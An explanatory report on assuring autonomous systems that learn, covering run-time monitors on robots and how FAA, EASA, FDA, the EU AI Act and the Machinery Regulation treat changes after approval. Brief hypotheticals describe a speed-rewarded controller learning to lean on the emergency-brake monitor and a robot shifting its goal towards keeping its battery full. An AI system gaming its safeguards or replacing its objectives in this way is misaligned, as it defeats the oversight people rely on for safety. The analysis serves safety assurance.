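*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a research workshop, describes a trial of run-time monitors on a robot designed to remove debris from orbit. The robot uses a camera to find a suitable place to grip an object, then grips it and pulls it closer. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for the existing system, including some on the choice of grip, collisions and the force applied. They used a program verifier to check the software and monitors to check the robot while it worked, both in simulation and on a physical test rig.

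The monitors could detect faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. The physical tests also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation, because the real hardware had limits the simulation lacked.

This is useful evidence that engineers can add monitors to an existing robot, but it gives little indication of how often the monitors would miss a fault. A monitor that caught 30 out of 30 planted faults might still miss almost 10 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. The trial also used planted faults rather than changes the robot had learned, which might be harder to anticipate. The workshop report describes assuring autonomous systems as an unresolved problem.

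### When learning breaks the monitor's assumptions

The loaded warehouse robot illustrates a general objection to monitors. They are supposed to remove the need to know what a system has learned, but their assumptions may depend on what it has learned.

This weakens the calculation for a possibly perfect safeguard. Suppose engineers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot has learned something that breaks an assumption. They can then be at most 80 per cent sure that the safeguard is perfect, even though its software hasn't changed. The bound on the failure probability therefore rises 200-fold, from one in a million to one in 5,000 (0.001 × 0.2).

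The robot may also come to rely on the monitor. A controller rewarded for speed could learn to drive straight at obstacles and let the monitor do the braking. Suppose the emergency brake fails once in 100,000 uses. If the robot needs it once a week, engineers can expect a failure about every 1,900 years, but that drops to about every five and a half years if the robot learns to use it 50 times a day.

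A false assumption can make a monitor dangerous. Rushby describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were recovering from a violent loss of control in May 1997. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which an automatic check treated as implausible. The check reset part of the electronics, and the pilots lost their instruments during the recovery. No learning was involved, but a learning system can also produce unusual readings that are correct.

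One option is to design for the worst case. A monitor that always uses the lower braking rate, and so acts at 2.4 metres, will protect the loaded robot too. But the empty robot will then stop a metre earlier than it needs to, which may make it useless in a narrow aisle. The worst case must also include loads that the robot has not yet learned to carry. Engineers can justify their choice of worst case more easily if there is a physical limit, such as an arm too weak to lift anything heavier than the loads they have tested.

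Engineers can also monitor the assumptions. The robot could weigh each load and make a test stop in an empty area before it drives among people. It could also count how often the emergency brake operates and request a new inspection if the number rises. Rushby, in *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems*, warns that sensors can't easily check every assumption, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs also have limits. The additional monitors rest on assumptions too, and Tate and colleagues say that engineers must verify the monitor and the switching logic by other means. This chain of checks can end at a component simple enough to verify thoroughly, such as a scale, provided that nothing the robot learns can alter it.

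Engineers could also let the monitor adapt, for example by recalculating the stopping distance from recent stops. But the monitor would then be a learning system too, and after a run of unusually short stops on a dry floor, it could brake too late on a wet one. A safer rule would let the monitor tighten its limits automatically but require a person to approve any loosening. The limits might then become so tight that the robot hardly moves, but this is easier to notice and usually less harmful than limits that are too loose.

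These replies work only for quantities that somebody has thought to measure. Suppose the robot learns to stack boxes on top of a rack. It still brakes as well as before and stops in time for every obstacle, but the boxes may fall on someone. The monitor's assumptions all still hold, and making it more accurate would not help. When a system gains a function like this, engineers need to block the function or suspend the licence until they have repeated the hazard analysis.

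## What regulators allow to change after approval

When a warehouse robot starts stacking boxes on a rack, its engineers may choose to repeat the hazard analysis. In regulated industries, the law also determines which changes a manufacturer may make on its own and which need new approval. US aviation and medical regulators treat such changes very differently, and most of the EU's rules for learning systems do not apply yet.

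### Aviation

An aircraft designer who wants to use a neural network has to show that it performs its intended function and that any failures are acceptably controlled. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for "learned AI", which stops changing before it goes into use. The designer can collect data in service, retrain the network and release an update, but each new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often updates can be released. The FAA sees an advantage in frequent updates, because the data collected for them reveal faults quickly and show how urgently each one needs fixing.

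Even a frozen network is harder to assure than conventional software, because engineers cannot trace its learned parameters back to the requirements for the whole aircraft. The FAA therefore wants to gain experience where failure matters least, such as on small drones. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

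The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. Assurance would have to cover the learning process. It might also need new regulations, such as a requirement for recurrent certification, similar to the renewable licence that Tate and colleagues proposed. Wilkinson and colleagues had been more optimistic about fitting an adaptive controller into the existing rules. The FAA gave this work a lower priority and expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. Its roadmap does not ban such systems, but manufacturers have no established route to getting them approved.

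The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. They respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and would create a framework that EASA could extend to further areas of aviation. EASA's first guidelines had a narrow target, which slides from NASA describe as supervised learning done off-line, before the system goes into use.

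The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, so it would not cover the reinforcement-learning controller that Konatala and colleagues flew on a Cessna Citation. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

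### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes before the manufacturer has made them. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to make a significant modification without a new application if it follows a plan that the FDA has authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for a device that uses AI. It should have three parts:

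- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes and the performance that each should achieve. It states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance.
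- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The guidance the FDA reissued in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, keeps the same three parts. It covers all three main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can end up with a device that is illegal to sell.

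The protocol should require the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. The comparison with the original matters in one of the FDA's examples, where software watches intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that the share of real emergencies it catches stays within a set margin of the original device's.

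Suppose the original catches 95 per cent of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the one before, ten updates could each lose 2 points and reduce the rate to 75 per cent. Comparing each update with the original keeps every version at 93 per cent or above, but showing that a version meets this limit requires a large test. If a version catches 95 out of 100 emergencies, the manufacturer can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it catches at least about 90 per cent. With 950 out of 1,000, the manufacturer can claim at least about 94 per cent.

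### Where a plan stops

The FDA's examples are all hypothetical. One begins with a planned improvement and leads to a new function. The software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its authorised plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and to make it work with additional X-ray machines. The manufacturer does both, and the results meet the plan's criteria, so no new submission is necessary.

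The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the software to recognise a collapsed lung. The software does this as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes, but the FDA would still require a new submission because the plan did not include this function. Even with equal accuracy, the new function adds a hazard that nobody assessed when the software looked only for tubes. Both kinds of alert would move X-rays up the same queue, so a false alarm about a lung could delay the reading of an X-ray that shows a misplaced tube.

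A plan can widen the range of inputs a device accepts, but in general planned changes must stay within the device's intended use and its indications, the conditions and patients for which it is meant. Software that analyses skin lesions may move to new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification in its plan, but adding a heat-sensing camera that the plan does not mention requires a new submission. A manufacturer can also plan to retrain a device for a particular group among the patients it already serves. In the FDA's example, the plan did not cover extending the device to patients outside the intended population, so that change requires a new submission.

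Even an improvement can require a new submission. In another of the FDA's examples, ultrasound software becomes better at examining some of the children it already serves, but the manufacturer cannot add this claim to the label without a new submission because the plan did not list it. In a third, the manufacturer of ventilator software makes a change that was in the plan but judges the results against a different standard from the one in the protocol, so it also needs a new submission. In a new submission, the manufacturer can refer to earlier ones for whatever has not changed.

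The intensive-care software raises a harder problem. After retraining, it turns out that it can predict when a patient will become unstable, which the old version could not do. The manufacturer must make a new submission to the FDA before adding prediction to the device's indications. But the software will still have this ability if the label doesn't mention it. If the alarm now sounds ten minutes before the emergency, nurses will start responding to predictions.

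The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs the changes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on such updates and discuss them with the agency early. Systems that learn in operation therefore have a possible route to approval that they lack in aviation. However, in the guidance's worked examples the manufacturer does the retraining and testing, so the examples show little about how a device that changed daily could pass its tests each day.

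### Medical devices with open-ended functions

A change control plan depends on the manufacturer being able to list what the device does. This is difficult for generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that these devices can change through their prompts, their safeguards or the underlying model, and that the FDA acknowledges they are harder to confine to an intended use. The underlying model often belongs to another company, so a device's behavior could change, as GPT-4's did between March and June 2023, even if the device's manufacturer retrained nothing.

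The FDA is considering an assessment for generative AI-enabled medical devices modelled on how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical* (2026) describes two stages. The first would test clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, and the second would check that the device works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The two stages would replace testing every possible input, which the FDA regards as impractical.

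The FDA's paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and British officials were still discussing how to build suitable frameworks in October.

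### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest conditions for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. A *substantial modification* after release requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

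Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan but involves less outside scrutiny, because providers of recruitment systems assess their own conformity and no authority has to approve the planned changes before release. The Act also doesn't advise providers to keep the list of changes short and specific, as the FDA does. A provider might write that its rankings "will adapt to each employer" and claim that this covers almost any change, though the authorities could later disagree.

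The Act also deals with *feedback loops*, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a recruitment system has a record of six successful employees from one college and four from another, although graduates of the two are equally good. It fills each year's ten vacancies from the college with more successes, and eight of every ten recruits succeed. After five years the record is 46 to 4. The system has learned nothing more about the second college, because it hired nobody from there, yet the record now appears to give strong evidence for its preference.

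Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate the risk of biased outputs affecting later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and deal with any feedback loops that remain. The recruitment system's developers could fill some vacancies at random, so that the record includes people the system would have rejected. EASA slides on its aviation proposal include a related requirement to examine training data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

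None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. This gives some providers a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if a newer version would be safer.

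### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to involve an independent assessment body in certifying safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One example would be a learned detector that stops a warehouse robot when a person comes too close. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a network that finished training before sale counts as self-evolving.

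The regulation lets a machine change, but the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if this could create a hazardous situation. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time.

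These limits work much like a Simplex envelope. The warehouse robot is allowed to find faster routes between the racks, but not to learn to open the door to the car park. The manufacturer would have to define that task and assess its risks before it could lawfully add the function.

### How the rules treat the four capabilities

In general, the FDA accepts planned gains in performance, sometimes accepts a planned wider domain, treats a new function as a new product, and has no category for a system that changes its goals. The other regulators' rules differ from this in several places.

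| Capability | FAA, learned AI | FDA, with an authorised plan | AI Act, high-risk systems | Machinery Regulation, self-evolving systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance | Assurance of each version | Allowed if planned and successfully tested | Allowed if planned and documented | Allowed within assessed limits |
| Wider inputs | Assurance of each version | Sometimes allowed, as with new cameras | Allowed if planned and documented | Allowed within the defined task and space |
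| New functions | Assurance of each version | New submission | New assessment if unplanned and outside the intended purpose | Not allowed beyond the defined task |
| New outcomes | No category | No category | No category | No category, but limits on task and space apply |

Aviation is the main exception for performance, because the designer must assure the new version even when the improvement was planned and the change is small. For AI that learns in operation, the FAA has no settled procedure for any of the four capabilities.

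The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not plan in the first assessment. Read literally, this would let a provider add a function after release without a new assessment, provided that the first one covered it. In effect, the provider would have assessed a product with two functions and released one of them later. The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, forbids the machine to acquire a new function by itself.

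The gap for new outcomes begins with the definitions of AI. Both the FDA and the FAA define AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives", so a system that replaced those objectives would no longer quite fit. The AI Act's definition is broader and includes implicit objectives. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends. If a delivery robot began to prioritise keeping its battery full over making deliveries, its intended purpose would still be delivery, because that is what the manufacturer sells it for. An authority could demand a new assessment only if the change affected the robot's compliance in some other way.

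The most powerful general-purpose models are a partial exception. Their providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the preamble to the AI Act mentions problems of control when a model does not follow human intent. These provisions treat a wrong goal as a risk to look for, but they don't specify what should happen to an approval when a goal changes. The FAA does, however, hold the designer, never the AI itself, responsible for the system's behaviour, and an unexpected goal would not change that.

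### Whether to freeze systems at approval

Freezing a system at approval helps because its test results still describe the product in use, and investigators can rerun the same version if something goes wrong. The people who work with it also have time to learn how it behaves. The FAA considers it essential for pilots to understand how their automation operates and malfunctions.

The argument against freezing the software is that the world continues to change. Suppose the feeding-tube software flags 90 per cent of misplaced tubes, so that out of 1,000 misplaced tubes a year it misses 100. Hospitals then switch half of their patients to a new tube that is harder to see, and the software flags only 60 per cent of those when they are misplaced. It now misses 50 of the old kind and 200 of the new, two and a half times as many as before, although the software is the same. Radiologists will still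 read these X-rays, but later, and liquid food may reach a patient's lungs in the meantime. The FDA allows for this by suggesting that a drift in the data could trigger retraining, and by asking how newer data will keep a device representative of current patients and care.

Reviewing an update also takes time. If the manufacturer has a version that restores the 90 per cent, a six-month review leads to about 75 additional missed tubes. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the update has a hidden fault, which would cause 300 more misses before anybody noticed. A review that always found the fault would prevent 30 misses on average, so it would do more harm than good. If the chance were one in three, the review would prevent 100 on average, which is more than the delay would cause. An advance plan shortens the delay while still requiring each update to be tested, because the FDA reviews the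 test method once and the manufacturer can then release each update as soon as it passes.

Manufacturers have an interest in quick approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The feeding-tube example shows that such delays can do real harm, though how much depends on the device. The FAA's caution is easier to defend because one bad update to an airliner could kill hundreds of people, and the physics of flight does not change from year to year. Damaged aircraft are an exception, because a frozen controller may be more dangerous for them than one that adapts.

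Users can stop using a frozen system in some settings and keep using it in others. Hospitals could stop relying on the software for the new tubes until an update arrives, as California took Waymo's cars off its freeways. But somebody has to notice that the setting has changed, so a frozen system needs monitoring almost as much as one that learns.

According to Mondaq, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving generative devices and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Useful devices would reach patients sooner, but the first patients would be exposed to any faults that monitoring later revealed. This trade-off is more reasonable when failures are discovered quickly. A radiologist will eventually see a tube that the software missed, but a patient who follows plausible but wrong advice at home may never find out why the treatment failed.
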